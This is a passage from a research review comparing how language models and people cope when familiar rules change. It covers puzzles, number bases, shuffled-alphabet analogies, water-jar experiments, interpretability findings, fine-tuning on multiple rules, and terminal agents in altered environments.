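| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Rewording helped every model, but the reasoning models gained only 5 to 11 points. o1 regained 9 of the 27 points it had lost when the puzzles became easier. It may have lost the other 18 because the reworded puzzles still resembled the originals, or because it looked for hidden difficulty in questions that had none.

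The written solutions contain more direct evidence of defaults. In 22 of the 97 altered puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to that of the original puzzle, and GPT-4o did so in 31. A model can also reuse the original solution and still answer correctly. On the chameleon question, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it used the long argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

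For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Only o3 solved 48 of the variations, and only GPT-4o solved 3. Instructions not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions raised the scores of five smaller models by only 5 to 10 points.

Neither study directly contradicts Jang and colleagues. GPT-4o and o3 differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so o3 may have done better for other reasons. Switching thinking on and off in the same model is a better test of the effect of reasoning, and those results varied by model. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

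### Everyday questions in 2026

More recent tests use simple questions whose obvious answer is wrong. They aren't strict changed-rule tests, because they don't state an altered rule and compare it with the usual one.

*BrainBench* (Yuzhe Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to get there. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking did best of the eight models tested. It gave correct answers 80.3% of the time and answered 74% of the questions correctly every time it was asked. There was no formal human baseline.

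Thinking raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about 3 points each. It helped most with questions about what people mean in social situations. On everyday physics questions, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 points lower with thinking, which Tang attributes to overthinking. But each category has only five questions, and although the paper mentions ten attempts per question, its totals and percentages are consistent with three. The 26.7-point drop would then be a difference of 4 answers out of 15, which is weak evidence of a general pattern.

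Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, another set of trick questions. By November 2026, the SimpleBench team had crossed out its claim that people outscored every model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models get elementary questions right every time. Google DeepMind released the exam in November. It has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a group counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeated attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. The best score on this measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

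The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the models depended on familiar wording. A model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than typical elementary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models got wrong.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most errors had more to do with seeing than with rules. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. The questions closest to a changed-rule test, which ask models to manipulate symbols by a strict rule or follow an instruction that goes against their natural response, make up only 21 of the 136 groups. Extra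 reasoning helped much more on text and symbol questions than on visual ones.

### What running code can and can't fix

In their study of o1, McCoy and colleagues suggested that adding a component that runs Python code might reduce the influence of probability. A program adds in base 9 as reliably as in base 10. Humanity's First Exam doesn't test this, because it excludes external tools.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) gives some evidence from letter puzzles. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl". In the changed version, the alphabet is in a different order, so the solver has to look up which letter follows "k". Language models did poorly on these problems, but GPT-4 could solve them when it could run code. It often used code to find exact positions in a list without being told to. The paper concludes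 that the models had trouble with counting, not with analogies in general.

Later models may have less need for code to count letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. No model did worse with reasoning on any of the five questions.

Code helps only if the model puts the changed rule into the program. A model that treats the rabbits as temporarily infertile can write a correct program for the Fibonacci sequence and still get the wrong answer. In the test with ThonPy, a version of Python that numbers items from 1, running the program unchanged in ordinary Python, which numbers them from 0, would produce the default error. The model would have to translate the program first, and ordinary Python would give no warning if the model skipped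 this step.

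## People given the same changed rules

A gap between default and changed-rule scores might be a weakness specific to language models, or any learner might show it after long practice with one rule. We need to give people the same kind of test to find out which. Psychologists ran similar tests long before language models existed.

### The water-jar experiments

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100 units. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Luchins gave people five practice problems that all required this method, B − A − 2C.

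He followed the practice problems with ones that had a shortcut. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, the practised method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but adding 15 and 3 is much easier. Most people who had practised used the long method, while nearly everyone in a group without practice used the short one.

The long, practised method still gives the right amount here, so using it is inefficient but not wrong. A problem that the practised method can't solve is closer to a changed-rule test. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, used one with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The practised method gives 9, and the solution is 14 − 8. In one of Luchins's experiments with schoolchildren, 58% failed a problem of this kind.

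Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the amount of practice. They gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems, then two problems with a shortcut, then one that only the short method could solve. The table shows the percentage of students in each group:

| Practice problems | Used the shortcut both times | Solved the problem that required the short method |
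|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 95 |
| 1 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 75 |
| 40 | 7 | 43 |

The groups had only 9 to 21 students each, so the percentages are rough. But a single practice problem was enough to make most students miss the shortcut, and after 40 practice problems, more than half failed when the usual method stopped working. The habit persisted even after that, and only 29% of the students with the most practice used the short method on both of the next two shortcut problems.

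People may keep a habit for several reasons. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports evidence that people look for another solution but keep starting with the wrong element. In a different puzzle, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* found that people could detect the alternative but were often unwilling to explore it. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* proposes that switching to a new way of representing a problem takes mental effort, which people try to avoid.

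These results resemble the finding that language models do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. The jar experiments have an advantage, because the experimenter controls how much practice each person gets, while outside researchers rarely know how often a rule appeared in a model's training data. However, nobody told the participants that the usual method would stop working, whereas a changed-rule prompt states the new rule. Even a vague warning helped in the jar task. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half used the simplest solution on the remaining problems.

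### Believable conclusions

People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and to reject a valid one when its conclusion is not. For example, someone might accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. This is easier to see if we replace roses with cats, which also need water.

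In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that language models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with what they would normally believe.

People would probably also lose some accuracy on logic problems with false premises, so GPT-4's 16-point drop on them isn't evidence of a failing specific to machines. Wu and colleagues didn't collect human scores, so we can't say whether people would lose more or less than GPT-4.

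### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have compared people and models on letter-string analogies, and they disagree about what the results mean. The dispute began in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training, so they changed the order of the alphabet.

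One shuffled alphabet, which the prompt gives in full, starts with "x y l k w b f z t n" and ends with "p d i c s e".

Suppose "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", and the task is to change "p d i c" in the same way. In the puzzle's reordered alphabet, n comes right after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is "p d i s". Someone who used the ordinary alphabet would answer "p d i d", a default error. The answer "p d i n" follows a cruder rule, replacing the last letter with n, and is also scored as wrong. These puzzles have no strictly correct answer, but the scoring follows what Webb and colleagues considered the most abstract rule.

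Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 six types of puzzle in this alphabet, with 50 examples of each. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four types: extending a sequence, replacing a letter with a later one, replacing a letter with an earlier one, and fixing a letter out of place. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require only the letters already in the puzzle. Hodel and West later added results from 121 undergraduates, who scored high on all six types. Webb had expected the altered puzzles to be much harder for people too.

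The test shuffled the alphabet and also used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3's scores also fell on most problem types when the steps were longer but the alphabet was normal, so the shuffled alphabet can't explain the whole drop.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more carefully. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and kept the step size at one. They recruited 136 people online, and each solved 14 puzzles. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75.3% right, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. As more letters were moved, people did about equally well, while the models got worse.

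GPT-4 understood the new order, since it was right at least 99% of the time when asked which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. About 39% of people's errors followed a different rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes made default errors, using the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. Lewis and Mitchell don't give a separate count of these errors.

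People didn't cope with everything. In a larger study with 263 participants, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added further differences between the example and the puzzle. One difference was to double every letter, so that the example showed "a b c d" and the puzzle showed "i i j j k k l l". These are the average scores over all the alphabets tested, in percent:

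| Added differences | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 19.5 |

People's advantage shrank from 30 points to less than 10 as the puzzles became harder. On puzzles with one added difference, their accuracy dropped substantially when symbols replaced the letters, so their steady scores on the simplest puzzles may partly reflect how easy those puzzles were.

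### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in April 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They blamed the low scores on trouble with counting, arguing that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet.

The version of GPT-4 that could run code usually did so to look up these positions. In the example above, "b f z t" becomes 6, 7, 8, 9 and "b f z n" becomes 6, 7, 8, 10, so the last number goes up by one. The letters "p d i c" are at positions 21 to 24, and changing 24 to 25 gives "p d i s".

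With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps, about the same as the people in the study (99 people for the one-letter steps and 97 for the two-letter steps). Some of its failures also fitted the counting explanation. It got 9 of 10 sequence-extension puzzles with two-letter steps wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the step. But it also failed all 20 puzzles about fixing a letter out of place, usually by following another rule that fitted the example.

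This first comparison was uneven because the version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning. The published version of *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, from May 2025, adds two controls. In the first, GPT-4 improved somewhat with chain of thought but still did worse than both people and the version with code. In the second, the researchers told the version with code not to use it, and it scored 22.5%, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. The code was evidently responsible for most of the improvement.

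Lewis and Mitchell answered the counting argument in their larger study of November 2024. They pointed out that a solver can see that s follows c without knowing that c is the 24th letter. GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly, and in their first study the models did nearly as well as people on puzzles that only extended a sequence. They also objected that arithmetic on letter positions defeats the purpose of the puzzles, which were designed to test general ideas such as "next".

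Their study also had people and models complete grids of numbers, such as one with the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank. When the blank was always in the bottom-right corner, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7% and people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. Because this test uses no alphabet, trouble counting through one can't explain GPT-4's drop.

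The code experiment settles one part of the disagreement by showing that GPT-4 could take an unfamiliar alphabet from the prompt, find a rule in the example and apply it to new letters, as long as a program looked up the positions. GPT-4 probably wasn't recalling old puzzles, since the code-running version did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles by itself, as people did.

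The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as analogy. In a separate check, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, though the distance was never more than two. They treat this as a counting problem that gets in the way of the real task. But a solver discovers the rule by noticing, for example, that n is one step after t, so Lewis and Mitchell can reasonably regard such counting as part of the task.

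Code also converts the unfamiliar letters into familiar numbers, much as a model might convert a base-9 sum to decimal. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. They limit their conclusion to analogies and accept that models may rely on something close to recall in other areas, such as logic.

Later papers treat the question as open. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, interprets the shuffled-alphabet results as evidence of weakness in several parts of analogical reasoning, including abstraction. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) calls the evidence conflicting. It adds that adults easily transfer analogies to new domains, and that even children seem able to when the domains have a similar structure.

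All the models in the dispute are old, and Lewis and Mitchell didn't test chain of thought or reasoning models. Newer models count letters far more accurately, so they should solve the shuffled-alphabet puzzles without code if counting was the main obstacle. If they count well but still fail, the obstacle must be something else.

### Ability and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired can make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to changed rules. They accept that people might do worse under an unfamiliar rule if time is short, but suggest that people have the general ability and can show it with enough time to think and correct themselves.

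The jar experiments offer some support for this hypothesis. In a speed test, experimenters told children that their principal and teachers would review their results and that the test would affect their grades. 95 of the 98 children (97%) failed to solve the problem that the practised method couldn't solve, compared with 58% under calmer conditions. The children could presumably still subtract one number from another. Anxiety may have affected them as much as lack of time.

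Models can also perform below their ability. GPT-4, for example, improved greatly in base 8 after a single worked example. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not have given the models enough room to work out their answers. They argue that worked examples provide more room but didn't close the gap in every base.

It would be unfair to excuse people's errors as poor performance while treating every model error as a lack of ability. To claim that people or models have an ability they didn't show, we need evidence that their scores recover under better conditions.

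### What a fair comparison needs

The shuffled-alphabet studies gave people and models different conditions:

| Study | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hodel and West | Instructions, plus an extra example to introduce the alphabet | The alphabet and the puzzle, with room for a short answer |
| Lewis and Mitchell, larger study | A solved example, and about 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles | The alphabet and the puzzle, with no written reasoning |
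| Webb and colleagues, first version | An example in a different format, and at most 10 minutes for 6 puzzles | Without code, the answer only; with code, written reasoning and another attempt after a refusal |

People and models should get instructions with the same explanation and the same number of solved examples. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt similar to the one people saw, including a solved example, but all three models did better with a shorter prompt. Different instructions probably don't explain the gap between people and models in their study.

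**Time** is harder to match, because a model's equivalent is the amount of reasoning it can write. People did better than the models in Lewis and Mitchell's larger study, but they had more than a minute per puzzle, while the models had to answer immediately.

People and models should either both have tools or both go without, because a person who could run the same code would probably also make fewer mistakes. People did better than GPT-4 with chain of thought in the most even comparison in the dispute, where both could reason step by step and neither had code.

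Whether a model scores above or below humans can also depend on who takes the test. On ordinary letter puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants scored higher than the undergraduates in the original 2023 study.

Researchers could make a similar comparison for base-9 addition. They would give people and models the same explanation, then test both in base 9 and base 10, with several time limits for people and several limits on reasoning for models. If the gap between the two bases closed for people as they got more time but remained for models however long they reasoned, that would be good evidence of a difference in ability.

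## How models compute under a changed rule, and what training does

A model can reach the right answer under a changed rule in at least two ways. It may run a general procedure that uses whatever rule the prompt gives, or it may work out the default answer and then correct it. Accuracy can't show which it did. Researchers with access to the model's internals can learn more by changing its internal values as it runs and observing the effect on the answer.

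### Adding one to the usual answer

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied off-by-one addition. The prompt contains sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 and ends with "3 + 3 =", which the model should answer with 7. The prompt doesn't include the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

Six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could all do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost always right after eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

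To find out how Gemma-2 9B did it, the researchers looked at its attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on an off-by-one prompt and on a matching prompt with normal sums, and record what each head produces.
2. Run the off-by-one prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the normal prompt.
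3. See whether the model's preference moves from 7 back towards 6. If it does, that head helped to add the extra one.
4. Repeat the search one stage earlier, to find the heads that supply information to the ones already found.

The results suggest the following account. At "1 + 1 =", the model first computes the usual answer, 2. The example then shows 3, and some heads record the mismatch. When the model reaches "3 + 3 =", other heads, which Ye and colleagues call function induction heads, attend to the example answers and pass on "add one". Heads in the last two layers combine this with the usual answer, 6, to produce 7.

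The researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the normal prompt. Accuracy with 16 examples fell from 86% to 0%, and Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads made little difference.

The replacement outputs came from a run in which the right answer was 6, but another experiment indicates that they carried "add one" rather than the 6 itself. The researchers took the heads' outputs during off-by-one addition and added them to a prompt with no addition in it, "2=2" followed by "3=". This pushed the model from 3 towards 4. Each head supplied only part of "add one". For example, one made the next number up more likely, while another made the unchanged number less likely.

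Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they found don't explain all of Gemma's behaviour. They searched for these heads using four-example prompts, on which Gemma was right only 33% of the time. However, they found similar heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral.

### The same correction in base 8

Disabling the same six heads also hurt Gemma's performance on four other tasks: adding two to every sum, moving multiple-choice answers along by one letter, shifting letters by two places as in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. On each task, Gemma gave more default answers. Some accuracy remained on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute to those two.

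It may seem odd that heads for adding one or two would matter in base 8. But a decimal sum is often only a small correction away from the base-8 answer. If the right-hand digits add up to less than 8, the decimal answer is already correct. If they add up to 8 or more, adding 2 fixes it. For 25 + 16, the decimal answer is 41 and the base-8 answer is 43. (A carry out of the left-hand column needs a further correction.)

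Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 100 prompts of each kind, each with 32 solved examples:

| Right-hand digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Changed the digits it should | Left the decimal answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 (no change needed) | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 14 | 83 |

On sums that needed correcting, most errors were default errors. Gemma could sometimes add the 2, but it hadn't learned when to. With the six heads disabled, Gemma left the decimal answer unchanged all 300 times.

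An overall score would not show this. Across the three kinds of sum, Gemma was right about which digits to change 41% of the time, but mainly because a third of the sums needed no change.

Gemma had to answer without a chain of thought. A model that writes out its steps can carry at eight in each column, so these results don't show how a reasoning model adds in base 8.

### Decimal sums behind calendar questions

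Llama-3.1-8B also uses decimal addition to work out months, even though they repeat after 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve.

The evidence comes from moving part of the model's internal state between prompts. When the researchers moved the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the state from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, though it sometimes answered 114 for reasons that aren't clear.

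This also showed where some mistakes came from. Llama often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. But when the researchers moved its internal state from such questions into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

Calendar questions follow a familiar convention rather than a changed rule, but they show why default answers need careful interpretation. The decimal sum is a useful step in these questions, whereas the draft answer in off-by-one addition is wrong until the model corrects it. An answer of 81 to 27 + 62 in base 9 could likewise come from a failure to convert the decimal sum to base 9. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't work out how it converts the sum.

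### Stored facts and contrary statements

An earlier paper, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tested models on prompts that contradict a fact learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, favoured the prompt's answer (here "Google") over the learned one ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, did so in about 70%.

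A few attention heads helped the stored fact win, mostly by making "Google" less likely rather than making "Apple" more likely. When the researchers made two of these heads in GPT-2 attend five times as strongly to the word "Google", the stored fact won 50% of the time, up from 4%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

The method worked less well on a newer model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised the share of answers giving the stored fact only from 15% to 22%. Llama is about the same size as Pythia, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama may use more attention heads for this task, or the method may have missed the important ones. Either way, findings from small models may not apply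 to frontier models, which are far larger and often closed to outside researchers.

The follow-up also suggests that GPT-2 was mostly repeating a sentence, not obeying the word "Redefine". When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced that word with "Fact Check" or "Review", GPT-2 still gave the prompt's version at least 96% of the time. But when they turned the second sentence into a question, which made copying harder, the share of answers giving the stored fact rose from 5% to 50% without any change inside the model. These experiments are therefore better evidence about copying than about following a new rule.

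### Examples with flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples could override the usual meaning of a word. In one task, the model had to label sentences as positive or negative. The researchers gave it 16 examples of each label, but swapped the labels so that a glowing review was "negative", and then gave it a new sentence to label.

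Answers were scored against the normal labels, so a score below 50% means the model was following the swapped ones. Small models mostly ignored the swap. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it always gave one of the two labels, it followed the swap about 77.5% of the time, only 13 points below its normal accuracy.

The researchers also tried labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". These reduced accuracy only a little in large models but much more in small ones. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped Google's PaLM models with the meaningless labels but made them worse at following swapped ones. As with programs, giving a familiar word a new meaning caused a different problem from using an unfamiliar word.

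These results seem to contradict the tests with redefined symbols, in which larger models did worse. One difference is that a Redefine prompt gives the new meaning once, while a flipped-label prompt shows the pattern 32 times. A single worked example removed most of PaLM's decline on Redefine.

Examples may also give the model something to correct. In off-by-one addition, the correction seems to start from the mismatch between the model's draft answer and the answer in the example. A statement that π is 462 includes no solved question to create that mismatch, so the model has to work out what the new value implies.

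A model's ordinary skill helps it follow some changed rules but not others. To follow swapped sentiment labels, a model still has to recognise a positive sentence, which larger models do better. Knowing the usual first digit of π doesn't help when π is redefined as 462.

These explanations are plausible but untested, since the studies used different models and tasks. A better comparison would teach the same models the same rule by a statement, by examples, and by both. Examples don't always help. A single example made GPT-4 worse at adding in base 11.

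### Training with meaningless labels

Training can make models rely more on examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 sets of language tasks, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters. The new labels didn't indicate what they meant, so the models had to learn their meaning from the examples in the prompt.

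The researchers then tested the models on new tasks with flipped labels, which the symbol tuning had not included. Accuracy in following the flipped labels rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 points for the largest. But the models had started far below chance because they kept using the labels' normal meanings. After training, they were still not significantly better than guessing on average, though they clearly followed the flipped labels on some tasks.

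On new tasks with normal labels and instructions, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly.

### Training on more than one rule

Symbol tuning requires the model to infer the rule. Other experiments state the rule in the prompt, train a model on one version of the rule and test it on another. In the card game from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

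The study compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Under the new card values, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the training prompts caused the problem, not imitation itself. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can learn to ignore that sentence. To check this, they stated a new rule in the prompt but marked the answers by the old one, so a high score meant the model was often still using the old rule.

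They also trained models on several stated rules, such as all three face cards counting as 8, or the jack, queen and king counting as 7, 8 and 9. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 12 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Right only under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 |
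| Answers only, several rules | 82 | 64 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning, one rule | 96 | 91 | 83 | 80 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning, several rules | 97 | 93 | 90 | 82 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 72 | 65 | 0 |

After training on answers under one rule, Llama kept using that rule's card values when the prompt changed them, almost as successfully as if the prompt hadn't changed. Training on several rules stopped this, and the model could then use a value of 5 for face cards, which they never had in training.

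The model still did badly when face cards counted as 12, probably mainly because it had difficulty with arithmetic on larger numbers. It did just as badly with cards showing ordinary numbers from 14 to 19, which needed no new rule. The same difficulty may explain part of the low scores in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

Models trained on worked reasoning solved most of the card problems, even when the training examples used only one rule. Variety in training mattered more in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, when the prompt renamed the four moves. After training on worked reasoning with fixed move names, Llama solved 21% to 43% of the puzzles under new names. When the names varied during training, it solved 95% to 99%.

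The worked reasoning came from another model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison with reinforcement learning less clear. Lin and colleagues also reported the version of each trained model with the highest average score on these tests, so all the results are probably somewhat too high. They tested only two games and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

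The explanation may still apply more widely. Writers rarely state that their numbers are in base 10, because they almost always are. A model trained on ordinary text therefore gets little practice in checking the base before adding, much as Llama got no practice in checking what a king was worth. An experiment could train one model on sums in many stated bases and another on decimal sums only, then test both on sums in a base that neither had seen.

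## Agents whose usual strategy no longer works

An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. Training on several stated rules can teach a model to check the prompt, but an agent's prompt often contains nothing about what has changed. For example, the agent's usual strategy may depend on being able to write to a certain folder. If it no longer can, it has to notice an error or an odd result, work out what is different and try something else.

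### Breaking one assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with agents that type commands into a computer terminal and read the output. They built the tests with an automated pipeline in which GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. The pipeline drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what the successful ones took for granted, for example that the folder `/workspace` is writable.
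3. It proposes a change that makes one of these assumptions false, such as making the folder read-only. It then builds the altered environment and writes a solution that should work there.
4. The pipeline runs the old and new solutions in the altered environment, and keeps the change only if the old one fails and the new one passes.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times and must succeed at least once. It also reviews these attempts to confirm that the successful ones dealt with the change and that none cheated.

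Some of the changes are easy to miss. In one task, the agent counts the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in log files. The altered version stores the same logs in a different text encoding, so the usual search command reports zero matches without an error message. In another task, a hidden setting makes the archiving program add "raw/" to the start of every file name.

Singh and colleagues compared each agent's success rate in three conditions, with the same goal and the same automatic check of the result:

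- **Original environment:** nothing has changed.
- **Unstated change:** the environment is different, but the instructions are the same as before.
- **Stated change:** the instructions also describe what is different, but not how to deal with it.

The loss from an unstated change is the original success rate minus the unstated-change rate. The share of this loss that the agent recovers when told about the change is:

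$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{stated}} - P_{\text{unstated}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{unstated}}}$$

For example, if an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the original environment, 60% when a change is unstated and 80% when it is stated, then stating the change recovers 20 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 67%.

The environment is already different when the agent types its first command. The agent's expectations therefore come from its training, not from anything that worked earlier in the run. (Changes that arrive during a run are a separate problem, which newer models such as GPT-6 Sol also often fail to identify, as Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaExploreBench*.)

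### How much success fell

The main test set has 140 tasks, each with an original and an altered version. Seven models attempted each version five times. This table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with the loss in percentage points:

| Model | Original environment | Unstated change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
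| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 |

A model's skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points in the original environment but trailed it by 12 after the change.

On two other test sets, the average loss was smaller, at 26.0 and 16.5 points, but the models also scored lower on the original tasks, which left less room for a drop. As a share of the original score, the average loss was 37% on the main set and 41% and 29% on the other two.

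Building the tests around GPT-5.5 could bias the comparison in either direction. The changes target GPT-5.5's strategies, which might make the tests unusually hard for it. But the pipeline keeps only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 can sometimes solve, which favours it. The changes also affected the other models' strategies, since every model used the altered part of the environment in more than 90% of its runs.

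### What telling the agent recovered

Telling the agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. This suggests that the agents could usually cope with the change once they knew about it, and that most of the loss came from having to discover it.

To discover the change, however, an agent has to see an error message, trace the cause and give up its first plan. A description at the start makes all of this easier, so the recovered share doesn't show that the agents had overlooked the evidence.

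When agents were told what was different, between 18% and 41% of the loss remained, depending on the model. Some of the agents that still failed may not have found a way around the obstacle, and others may have made mistakes in the extra steps the obstacle required. An agent might also have read the description and used its usual command anyway.

Changed-rule tests are designed to detect this last kind of failure. In both changed-rule tests and tests with altered environments, the prompt states a change and the model does worse than on the familiar version. However, a changed-rule prompt gives the model the rule to follow, while a description of an altered environment leaves the agent to find its own solution. For example, telling an agent that the logs use a different encoding doesn't tell it how to count the lines.

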